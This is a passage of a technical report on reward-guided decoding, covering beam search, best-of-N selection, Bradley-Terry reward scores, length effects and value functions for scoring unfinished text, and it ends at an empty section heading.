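# Choosing between decoding beams by reward-model score

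## Beams, reward models and the scores that connect them

Reward-guided decoding methods steer what a language model writes without retraining it. The language model, here called the base model, proposes several continuations of a prompt. A second model, the reward model, gives each continuation a score meant to reflect how good it is, and a selection rule keeps some and drops the others. Researchers use these methods to make answers more helpful or less harmful, and to pick correct solutions from several attempts at a math problem. The methods differ in when they compute scores and how they use them.

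### Writing one token at a time

A language model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, until it picks a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text $y$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

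$$\pi(y \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In practice programs add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking and avoids very small numbers.

The rule for picking tokens is separate from the model. *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes random rules, which draw each token according to its probability, from deterministic ones. The simplest deterministic rule is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. It often misses the most probable text because, as *Neural Text Generation* (2017) points out, the best path overall may include a token that was not the most probable at its step. Suppose a text can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the best follow-up has probability 0.5 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding opens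 with "The" and produces a text with probability 0.30, although opening with "A" could give 0.36. Checking every path would find the most probable text, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{94}$ texts of twenty tokens.

### Beam search, step by step

Beam search is the standard compromise. It keeps $k$ unfinished texts alive at once, where $k$ is the beam width:

1. Start from the prompt with nothing written.
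2. Expand: extend each surviving text with every possible next token.
3. Score: add the new token's log-probability to the running total of the text it extends.
4. Prune: keep the $k$ highest totals and delete the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies, then return the finished text with the highest total.

With $k=2$, both "The" and "A" are kept after the first round of the example above, and the 0.36 path scores highest in the second. With $k=1$, the procedure is greedy decoding. Older papers use "beam" for the whole set of partial texts kept, but in work on multi-step reasoning the word typically means one partial text, according to *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026). This report uses the second sense from here on. A beam's prefix is the part written so far.

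The rule for when to stop can noticeably affect beam search's results. In *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2022) found that popular libraries set finished texts aside and stop once there are $k$ of them, while much of the research literature assumes a version in which finished texts keep competing with unfinished ones until the top $k$ are all complete. On XSUM, a set of news articles to summarise, the library version scored 34.4 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, the textbook version 33.1, and greedy decoding, which keeps only one candidate text, 34.3. The scores of the two beam search versions differed more from each other than either did from the greedy score.

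### Where the reward model comes in

Ordinary beam search looks for probable text, which is not necessarily good text. The smallest fix changes only the final choice and leaves steps 1 to 4 as they are. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses a search of this kind, in which beams are pruned by log-probability alone and a reward model picks the winner from the $k$ finished texts.

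A reward model can also join the log-probability at every step. In *ARGS* (2024), whose name stands for "alignment as reward-guided search", a candidate token $v$ receives the score

$$\text{score}(v)=\text{LM}(v \mid x_{<t})+w\cdot r([x_{<t},v])$$

where $\text{LM}$ is the base model's own output for that token, $r$ is the reward model's score for the text with $v$ appended, and $w$ is a weight. The weight acts as an exchange rate. At zero the reward model has no influence, and as $w$ grows the reward term decides almost everything. The base model still draws up the shortlist, though: when *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) ran the greedy version as a baseline, only the 25 most likely tokens at each step were eligible.

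The third option is to replace the log-probability with the reward score altogether. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form, in which the base model samples several blocks of text to continue each beam, the reward model scores every extended prefix, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. The base model's probabilities then affect the search only through which blocks are sampled. This still restrains the search, though less than it may seem. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) relies on this restraint deliberately, since sampling only a handful of continuations keeps the search close to what the base model would have written on its own.

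Beam searches are typically small. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) keeps four beams and samples 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, so the reward model ranks 16, 32 or 48 candidates per step. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a language model uses a rubric to score the potential of each partial answer from 0 to 100, and the largest search samples 20 continuations per step and keeps five. Some implementations rank beams by the score of the latest prefix, while others, including the beam search in *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a total accumulated over all the steps so far. A beam that starts badly and then recovers can survive under the first rule but be dropped under the second.

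### Best-of-N and greedy choice as the two extremes

In best-of-N, the base model writes $N$ complete texts independently, the reward model scores each one, and the program returns the highest scorer, with no pruning along the way. Zhou and colleagues show that a single procedure covers both best-of-N and beam search. It has three settings: how many beams it keeps each round, how many continuations the base model samples for each beam, and how long each continuation is.

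| Procedure | Beams kept | Continuations per beam | Length of each continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1 | N | the whole text |
| Reward-guided beam search | several | several | a block or reasoning step |
| Step-by-step greedy choice | 1 | several | a block or reasoning step |
| Ordinary beam search | several | the whole vocabulary | one token |

Best-of-N chooses once, among complete responses. Step-by-step greedy selection chooses after every block, based only on the text so far, and never goes back. Reward-guided beam search falls between them because it carries several prefixes forward, which postpones part of the choice.

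Choosing between partial responses early saves many samples when the scores are good. If a solution needs ten particular steps in a row and the base model produces each one half the time, a complete sample gets all ten right once in 1,024 attempts on average. A search that chooses after each step needs only a few samples per step, provided that the scorer recognises the right one every time. In experiments, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates by choosing block by block, as reported in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), four candidates per 16-token block earned more reward than best-of-16 over whole 256-token responses. Both papers measured reward with a scoring model, so these results don't establish whether the texts were better.

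The drawback is that pruning is irreversible. He and colleagues construct a case in which the right token has probability $1/C$ at each step, and prove that log-probability beam search loses the right answer at least half the time, even with up to $C^2/16$ samples per prefix. The construction is artificial (it needs $C$ of at least 50 and a vocabulary far larger than $C^4$, well beyond six million tokens), but the mechanism is ordinary. Rare tokens that are sampled by chance look more probable than they are, and they displace the right prefix.

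Both extremes are in current use. *GPRM* (2026), a study of a reward model for reasoning steps, reports results for best-of-8 and for a greedy search with eight candidates per step. In the greedy search, the base model writes each candidate out to the end before the reward model evaluates the current step, so the evaluation can account for the step's consequences. This recovers some of the benefit of evaluating complete answers, as best-of-N does, but requires generating eight full endings at every step.

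### How a reward model learns from pairs

The most common reward models start from comparisons. Human annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, a survey of the field, describes the usual architecture as a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number. During training the model scores the two responses separately, and a formula that goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 turns the two numbers into a predicted preference:

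$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,A)-r(x,B))}}$$

Here $A \succ B$ means an annotator prefers $A$ to $B$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the brackets is the score gap. Training minimises $-\log P$ for the response the annotator chose, which pushes that response's score up and the other's down. The push is proportional to $1-P$, so it is large when the model orders a pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the gap in favour of the chosen response grows.

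If three beams for one prompt score 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, the gap between the top two is 0.7. Since $\sigma(0.7)\approx 0.67$, the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer the top beam to the runner-up about 67% of the time. The top beam leads the last by 2.4, which gives about 92%, and the runner-up leads the last by 1.7, which gives about 85%. In odds, the top beam is favored 2.0 to 1 over the runner-up, and the runner-up 5.5 to 1 over the last beam. Multiplying these gives the top beam's odds over the last, 11 to 1. Giving each text a single score always forces this consistency on the predictions, whether or not human preferences have it.

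Adding 10 to all three scores changes none of the gaps between them, so every prediction stays the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore concludes that a single Bradley-Terry score has no meaning as a probability, and that a score of 2.1 doesn't show that a text is good, correct or even acceptable. All three beams might be terrible. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, training also allows the model to add a different constant for each prompt, so a text that scores 2.1 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a text that scores 1.4 on another. The formula supports comparisons only between beams that answer the same prompt.

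The logistic function converts a gap between two scores into a preference probability only if the scores were trained under the Bradley-Terry model. If a judge marks answers from 0 to 100, applying the function to a gap of 7 marks would give a meaningless 99.9%.

### Scoring finished and unfinished texts

Wu distinguishes reward models by how much text they score at a time. An outcome reward model scores a finished text as a whole. A process reward model scores the intermediate steps, so it might give the first three lines of a mathematical solution high scores and the fourth a low one. Best-of-N can use either kind. Beam search has to score unfinished texts, which outcome reward models aren't trained on. An outcome reward model will still return a score for half an answer, but that score may be unreliable, and users can't tell this from the score alone.

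What a reward model learned from matters more than its label. Quamar and colleagues, for instance, list a small general-purpose model fine-tuned on human preference data among their process reward models, and use it to score partial responses to harmful requests. A model trained only on final outcomes can also give useful scores to prefixes. In the beam searches of *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, one such model stayed competitive. With 12 continuations per beam and the larger scorer, it trailed the best method, which also learned from steps, by 4.9% on two sets of mathematics problems. A process model trained on pseudo-labels for the steps did substantially worse.

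### The score and the true reward

A reward model estimates the quality of a text, and the estimate can be wrong. He and colleagues write $r^{\star}$ for the true reward, the quality that matters, and $\hat r$ for the approximation that a program can compute. They assume a limit on the average squared difference between the two over texts that the base model would ordinarily write. The error can still be large on some unusual text, and a search for high scores may well find that text. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives a point past which extra candidates lower the quality of the output, an effect known as over-optimisation.

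A preference-trained reward model's estimate can be wrong in two ways. The 67% in the example is a prediction of what annotators would choose, and that prediction may be inaccurate. The annotators may also choose badly, for example by preferring a confident answer with an invented reference to a hesitant but correct one. If so, the beam at 1.4 has the higher true reward, but even a perfectly trained reward model would rank it second.

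How well an experiment can detect a gap between the reward model's score and true quality depends on the task. In mathematics, a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Mudgal and colleagues ran one set of tests with response length as the reward, where the final score and the true reward are the same by definition. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no such check, so researchers often use another model as the judge. Quamar and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4.1 in place of human raters. A higher win rate from such a judge means that the two models agree, which is some evidence of quality but not a measurement of it.

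People who build these systems disagree about how to use the scores. Some would choose the beam with the highest score. Others would judge an unfinished beam by the text it will become, compare beams head to head instead of scoring each separately, or use the score to guide the choice without maximising it. Much of the disagreement depends on three questions that experiments can address: whether early scores predict the quality of the finished text, whether head-to-head judgments work better than separate scores, and when a wider search makes the chosen text worse.

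## The view that the beam with the highest score should win

The simplest way to use a reward model is to return the beam with the highest score. The score is the program's best estimate of quality, so by that estimate any other choice would be worse. In the previous section's example, with scores of 2.1, 1.4 and −0.3, only the top beam has a better than even predicted chance of beating each of the others. The only setting to tune is the number of candidates, and the rule works with any reward model that can rank texts.

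### Why a correct order is enough

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this view for best-of-N. If a reward model ranks every pair of texts the way the true reward does, then the highest-scoring of any N texts from the base model also has the highest true reward. No selection rule can do better than returning the best available text, so no other reward model would give a higher average true reward.

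Developers also use reward models to change a language model's weights, and Razin and colleagues prove that a correct order isn't enough for this. The scores must also spread out over the texts the language model is likely to write, or training barely progresses. The researchers took a strong existing reward model as the true reward and squeezed its scores together without changing their order. A language model trained on the squeezed scores improved more slowly than with ordinary reward models, even though those ordered only 59% to 66% of pairs of that language model's own texts correctly. Best-of-N would choose the same texts with the squeezed scores, because it uses only their order.

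A reward model can also work well for training but badly for best-of-N. One of their proofs uses a reward model that ranks a single good text highest and orders almost every other pair of texts backwards. Training on it raises the true reward quickly. In best-of-N, the same reward model would return the worst of the N candidates whenever that one good text wasn't among them.

No real reward model ranks every pair correctly, but choosing the highest-scoring beam can still be the best rule if the errors are similar for all the candidates. Suppose that the true rewards of texts for a prompt follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each score is the true reward plus a random error. If the errors also have standard deviation 1, the best estimates of the true rewards for beams scoring 2.1 and 1.4 are 1.05 and 0.70, so the first beam is still the better choice. If the error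 instead has standard deviation 2 for the first beam and 0.5 for the second, the estimates become 0.42 and 1.12, and the second beam is the better choice. We can't tell which case applies from the two scores alone. A very wide search also tends to find texts with large errors, which is one reason true reward can fall when N is large.

### How well real reward models pick

A reward model's accuracy also depends on the source of the texts it scores. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on texts by the language model whose outputs it would later score. It ranked 66% of that language model's pairs correctly, and 63% of pairs from a general dataset. Another reward model, trained only on the general dataset, ranked 59% of the language model's pairs correctly and 76% of the general ones. Best-of-N chooses among the base model's own texts, so the first reward model would probably select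 better, although the second would score higher on a benchmark built from other models' texts.

Such a benchmark can still be a good guide. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models on 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unused questions from real users. In five of the six subsets, the reward model scores four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing gets 25%. The last column shows the results for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the reward model with the best average.

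| Subset | Prompts | What the right response does | Score of the best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | meets an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | solves the problem | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | complies or refuses as appropriate | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 |
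| Ties | 102 | gives any one of several correct answers | 81.2 |

All 21 leading models that Malik and colleagues list scored lowest on the precise instruction following subset. Fourteen scored below 50% on it, so choosing the response they scored highest would break the user's constraint more often than not, even with a correct response among the four. Their scores on mathematics and factuality were also well short of perfect.

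To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects responses, the researchers had one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests covering mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. For each prompt, they then graded the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest, as if it were the language model's only answer. Average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance after selection. The factuality subset was the best single predictor, while the focus and ties subsets were weaker.

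That strongly supports using a ranking benchmark to choose a best-of-N selector, with two qualifications. First, the language model was deliberately fairly weak, because stronger models got so many of their 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made less difference. Second, the 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent, which tends to raise a correlation, and the benchmark is less helpful for choosing between models of similar quality. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues report in detail, one with a benchmark score of about 59 reached 53.0 after selection, while another with about 67 reached only 50.0.

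Those 17 reward models also show the contrast between selection and training. The best one for selection reached 56.4 but was nearly useless for training, where its scores raised a language model only from 54.1 to 54.5. The best one for training raised the same starting model to 60.7. Malik and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the reward model and the language model being descended from different models.

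### Which scores can be compared

As the previous section explained, training allows a reward model's scores to include a different constant for each prompt, and sometimes the constant is unknown. Direct preference optimisation, for instance, trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Developers can then score a text by comparing the probability the trained model gives it with the probability the original model gave it. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) points out that the full formula for this reward has an extra term that depends only on the prompt. Calculating the term would mean summing over every possible text, but a program that compares responses to one prompt can leave it out.

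A fixed cut-off for all prompts, such as accepting anything above 2, could therefore reject every good answer to one prompt and accept every bad answer to another. Percentage gains can also mislead. *ARGS* reports an average reward 19.56% higher than that of greedy decoding. A rise from 5 to 6 is a 20% gain, but if every score were 10 points higher, the same rise would be under 7%. The average difference between two methods' scores on the same prompts would stay the same.

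Scores from different reward models also can't be compared directly. To test whether reward models favour particular writers, Malik and colleagues first converted the scores for each prompt into ranks, because the models' score ranges differed so much. They found that reward models tend to score texts slightly higher when they come from the language model the reward model was built on, or from its close relatives. This bias would affect the choice of a program that pools candidates from several language models.

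Within one prompt, the order survives far more than an added constant. Any transformation that always turns a higher number into a higher number keeps the same beam on top:

| Transformation | First beam | Second beam | Third beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| Add 10 | 12.1 | 11.4 | 9.7 |
| Double | 4.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| Exponential | 8.17 | 4.06 | 0.74 |
| Logistic | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.43 |

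Adding 10 is the only one of these changes that preserves the predicted preference probabilities. Doubling the scores, for example, raises the first beam's predicted chance of being preferred to the second from 67% to 80%, but the same beam still has the highest score.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a formula that makes the point exactly. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh text from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two texts have the same score, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

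$$\pi^{(N)}(y\mid x)=F(y)^N-F^-(y)^N$$

The first term is the chance that all N candidates score no higher than $y$, and the second removes the cases where all of them score lower. Suppose the base model can write only three texts, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from worst score to best. With four candidates, best-of-N returns them about 6%, 35% and 59% of the time, whatever their exact scores.

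The view also assumes that a single number can represent quality. Some reward models return separate scores for qualities such as correctness, readability and verbosity. A beam can then score above the others on one quality and below them on another, and there is no single highest score until someone decides how much each quality counts.

### Adding the reward to the log-probability

Scale stops being harmless once a rule adds the reward to something else. Take two beams for the same prompt. Beam A has log-probability −12 and score 2.1, and beam B has −10.5 and 1.4. The reward model prefers A, while the base model considers B about 4.5 times as likely, since $e^{1.5}\approx4.5$. Under a rule that adds $w$ times the reward to the log-probability, A wins only if

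$$-12+2.1w>-10.5+1.4w \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad w>\frac{1.5}{0.7}\approx2.14$$

| Weight $w$ | Total for A | Total for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12.0 | −10.5 | B |
| 1 | −9.9 | −9.1 | B |
| 2 | −7.8 | −7.7 | B |
| 3 | −5.7 | −6.3 | A |

Adding 10 to both scores still changes nothing, because both totals rise by $10w$. Doubling the scores halves the threshold to 1.07. Passing the original scores through the logistic function shrinks the gap from 0.7 to about 0.09 and raises the threshold to about 17. So a weight that works for one reward model may be far too strong or too weak for another, even if both models rank every text identically.

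In practice, people find the weight by trial. *ARGS* uses 1.5 for one family of models and 2 for another, the values that gave the highest average reward on validation data. In tests on conversations from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, average reward rose and then fell as the weight grew, and large weights also made responses less coherent with their prompts. The same reward model guided the search and measured the results, so a gap between score and true reward can't explain the fall. *ARGS* suggests that a heavy weight may favour tokens that score well immediately over ones that lead to a better whole. Scores for unfinished texts are often unreliable in this way.

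*ARGS* also includes a small direct test of taking the maximum. The greedy version always picks the token with the highest combined score, while a second version samples tokens, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be picked. The greedy version had a higher average reward (6.87 against 6.56) and practically the same coherence, but its texts were more repetitive, with a diversity score of 0.670 against 0.772.

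The outside evidence for the method is weaker than it looks because the reported percentages count ties as successes. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated those from *ARGS* as good as or better than greedy decoding's 64.33% of the time. Against two common random sampling rules, *ARGS* did as well or better 54.33% and 55.33% of the time. If a fifth of the comparisons behind the 54.33% figure were ties, *ARGS* would have won about 34% and lost about 46%.

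### What length does to the sums

Each extra token lowers a text's log-probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged, whereas a reward model gives the whole text one score regardless of length. A rule that combines the two therefore penalizes length. At an average of −0.5 per token, ten more tokens lower the log-probability by 5, and if the reward score has a weight of 2.5, it must rise by 2 to offset that.

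Suppose beam A in the example is 24 tokens long and beam B is 15. A averages −0.5 per token and B −0.7, so A is the more predictable text per token, and its total is lower only because it is longer. If the program divides each log-probability by length before adding the reward, A has both the higher log-probability and the higher reward, so it wins at every weight. *ARGS* avoids this problem within each step, because all the candidate tokens extend the same prefix by one. The problem returns when a search compares finished beams of different lengths.

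If rewards are added up over steps, subtracting the same constant from every step score can change which beam wins. Say one beam has five steps that score 0.5 each and another has three that score 0.7 each. The totals are 2.5 and 2.1, so the first beam wins. Subtract 1 from every step score and the totals become −2.5 and −0.9, so the second wins. The constant would cancel in a comparison of two whole-text scores, but here it is subtracted more times from the beam with more steps. Averaging over steps, or using only the last step's score, removes this particular dependence.

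Reward models often have a taste for length as well, which pulls the other way. Nothing guarantees that the two effects cancel.

### Ties and tiny gaps

Liu and colleagues give an example with three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. The same explanation with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" is wrong and scored 4.47. A longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66, so taking the maximum returns the longer wrong answer. Without that answer, the correct one wins by only 0.01, which would mean a predicted preference of 50.25% on a Bradley-Terry scale.

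A defender of the maximum can reply that if two beams score almost the same, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. That's right when the texts are about equally good, as with "red" and "green" in answer to a request for a colour of the rainbow. It's wrong in the Schrödinger's cat example, where the two short texts differ by one word and one of them is false. A tiny gap alone doesn't show whether two texts are equally good or the reward model can't distinguish them.

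The ties subset of *RewardBench 2* tests part of this. It credits a reward model for scoring every correct answer above every incorrect one, and for keeping the gap between correct and incorrect answers larger than the spread among the correct ones. The second requirement is stricter than best-of-N needs, since best-of-N returns one text and only needs a correct answer to score highest. But it matters to anyone who treats a small gap as a sign of similar quality.

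Reward models can score an incorrect response above a correct one because of its style. Liu and colleagues made concise, detailed and formatted versions of correct and incorrect responses and tested nearly 40 reward models on them. When the incorrect response had the more attractive style, even leading models picked the correct one only 46.6% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing. Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But if the candidates for a prompt vary a lot in length or formatting, the top score may partly reflect presentation.

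Exact ties are common when a general language model does the scoring. Malik and colleagues asked such models to rate each of four responses from 1 to 10 and found that they often gave several the same score. When candidates tie for the highest score, many programs return the first one in the list. Choosing at random among the tied candidates at least avoids favouring whichever came first.

### How far best-of-N moves from the base model

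Another argument for the maximum is that best-of-N changes the base model's behaviour by a limited and known amount. The standard measure is KL divergence. For each text the rule returns, take the logarithm of how much more likely the rule makes it than the base model did, then average over the texts the rule returns. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Researchers usually quote the figure

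$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The formula is easy to derive if every text is very unlikely. Each text has a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the base model's output that scores below it. The base model's ranks are uniformly distributed, so the highest of $N$ ranks has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the divergence is the average of $\log N+(N-1)\log u$ under that density. The average of $\log u$ is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N-(N-1)/N$.

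Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many papers treat as exact, gives an upper bound, and that the true divergence can be much smaller. If the base model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats, however large N gets. For long answers, where the same text hardly ever comes up twice, the formula is close to exact.

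Beirami and colleagues also prove that the win rate is at most $N/(N+1)$. The win rate is how often the selected text outscores a fresh text from the base model, and it has this limit because the fresh text has a one in $N+1$ chance of scoring highest of all $N+1$ texts.

| N | Most KL divergence, in nats | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
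| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% |

Going from 16 candidates to 256 takes 16 times as much compute and raises the highest possible win rate, as measured by the reward model's own score, by less than six percentage points.

Best-of-N returns one of N texts sampled from the base model, so it can make any text at most N times more likely. If the base model writes a text once in a million attempts, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million. This limit is reassuring about rare disasters, but less so about common faults that the reward model happens to score highly.

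*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same KL bound differently and also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction by $N-1-\log N$. At $N=16$ that is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for the first bound. Best-of-16 makes no text more than 16 times as likely, which limits the first divergence, but it makes many texts that the base model would often write extremely unlikely, which raises the second. A text from the lower-scoring half of the base model's output is returned only if all 16 candidates come from that half, which happens about once in 65,000 attempts.

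These guarantees get much looser when a search selects block by block. A 256-token response in 16-token blocks requires 16 choices. With four candidates each time, every choice can add up to 0.64 nats, for a total of up to 10.2. Choosing block by block needs fewer candidates, but using only four at a time is less cautious than it sounds. Beirami and colleagues extend their bound to this kind of search.

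### Where laboratories use a scoring model to choose

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. That figure was an average over ten trials without parallel attempts. For a separate set of "high compute" results, Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel. According to R&D World, it discarded the fixes that broke visible tests and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest, which raised the result to 82%. The gain of nearly five points can't be credited to the scoring model alone, because the tests had already removed some bad candidates.

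Earlier that year, in a post about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had described experiments with several ways of choosing among independent lines of reasoning: taking the most common answer, having a second language model check the work, or using a learned scoring function. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes the passage. Taking the most common answer works only where answers can be matched, as in mathematics. A scoring model is more useful for bug fixes, because two correct fixes may share hardly any code.

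Some headline results don't depend on selection. *SWE-bench*, a third-party summary, lists Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026, at 93.9% on the same 500 problems, averaged over five trials. This average measures the quality of a typical attempt rather than the best one picked by a scoring model.

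## The view that an unfinished beam should be judged by what it will become

Choosing the beam with the highest score makes sense only if the scores are meaningful, and an ordinary reward model's score for an unfinished text may mean very little. A second view is that we should judge a prefix by the finished texts it could lead to, so a clumsy opening that usually leads to a good answer is better than an elegant one that usually doesn't. But a prefix has many possible endings, and there are several reasonable ways to summarize them in one number.

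### What an ordinary reward model's score means on a prefix

When a reward model learns from pairs, the training formula uses only its scores for the two finished texts. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can therefore fit its training data perfectly while giving any score to a prefix. The paper's example is a model that scores finished texts correctly but gives every prefix 0. A search that used this model token by token would get no guidance until the last token.

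That is the worst case. A real reward model scores prefixes with the same network that scores finished texts, so its prefix scores could still carry some information. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested seven reward models trained in the usual way. They picked the preferred response in 84% to 94% of test pairs when they scored full responses, but in only 48% to 60% when they scored the first half of each response. Guessing would get 50%.

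More encouragingly, Quamar and colleagues report that on 50 prompts, an ordinary reward model's scores for partial responses correlated with its final scores, and that the correlation grew as the responses got longer. Some of that growth is unavoidable, since the partial response eventually becomes the finished one. A correlation across prompts can also come from the constant that a reward model adds to every score for a given prompt, which doesn't help a search choose between beams for that prompt.

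### Three values of a prefix

Let $z$ be a prefix and $y$ a finished text that starts with $z$. The base model $\pi$ gives each possible ending a probability, and the reward model gives each finished text a score $r(x,y)$. Three summaries of those scores are in use:

$$V_{\text{avg}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

$$V_{\max}(z)=\max_{y\text{ starts with }z} r(x,y)$$

$$V_{\beta}(z)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

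The average, which Mudgal and colleagues use, is the expected score if the base model finishes the text once without further guidance. The best reachable reward ignores how likely each ending is. The log-average-exponential exponentiates the scores before averaging them, which gives high scores extra weight, and then takes a logarithm to return to the original scale. The temperature $\beta$ sets how much extra weight high scores get.

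Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove that the log-average-exponential always lies between the average reward and the best reachable reward. It approaches the best reachable reward as $\beta$ goes to zero and the average as $\beta$ goes to infinity. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes it as a "soft-optimistic" evaluation, but in that paper a larger parameter value means more optimism, the reverse of the convention here.

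Suppose half of prefix A's completions score 10 and half score 0, while all of prefix B's score 6.

| How the prefix is judged | A | B | Favoured prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 5 | 6 | B |
| Best reachable reward | 10 | 6 | A |
| Log-average-exponential, $\beta=1$ | 9.3 | 6 | A |
| Log-average-exponential, $\beta=20$ | 5.6 | 6 | B |
| Expected best of four completions | 9.375 | 6 | A |

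The log-average-exponential switches from favouring A to favouring B as $\beta$ rises past about 12.2. In the last row, all four of A's completions score 0 only one time in 16, so the expected best is $10\times 15/16$. With just two completions, A's expected best would be 7.5, which is still enough to favour it.

### Which value is right depends on what happens next

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that the average is the right score when a program commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. If the program collects several finished texts and chooses among them later, a prefix's value also depends on how the program will choose and what it has already collected.

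Suppose the program in the example already has a finished text that scores 6 and can complete one more prefix. Completing B leaves it with a 6. Completing A gives it a 10 half the time and otherwise leaves it with the 6, so the expected result is 8. If the program already has a 10, neither prefix is worth completing. So no single score for A can be right in both situations. The argument for A also depends on the reward model giving the good ending a high score.

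The log-average-exponential suits a program that keeps steering until the end of the text but is penalized for departing from the base model. *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is exactly the best achievable reward after subtracting a penalty of $\beta$ per nat of KL divergence. In the example, always steering A into its good half produces a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. At $\beta=1$, subtracting the penalty leaves 9.3, the value in the table. At $\beta=20$, the penalty would be 13.9, more than the whole reward. The best compromise then raises the chance of a good ending only from 50% to 62%, which earns 6.2 with a penalty of 0.6. The resulting 5.6 is less than the 6 that B earns without steering.

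On these grounds, Zhou, Wang and colleagues criticise methods that steer by the average. The proof by Mudgal and colleagues that the average is optimal assumes that the program steers only the next token and the base model writes the rest. But the program also steers later tokens, so the average understates what it can achieve. In experiments on school mathematics problems, *Q♯* reached higher accuracy with less divergence than two methods based on the average. The method of Mudgal and colleagues did about as well as *Q♯* on a puzzle about finding a path through a graph.

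Much of the disagreement disappears when an answer is either right or wrong. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a prefix as the probability that the final answer will be correct, which is the average of a reward that is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one prefix succeeds 30% of the time and another 20%, the first has the higher average and the higher log-average-exponential at every $\beta$. It is also more likely to produce a success in any given number of independent completions. Only the best reachable reward is the same for both, since each can reach 1. So the choice between the average and the log-average-exponential changes the ranking only when rewards can take intermediate values, as they do for helpfulness.

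### Fitting a value function

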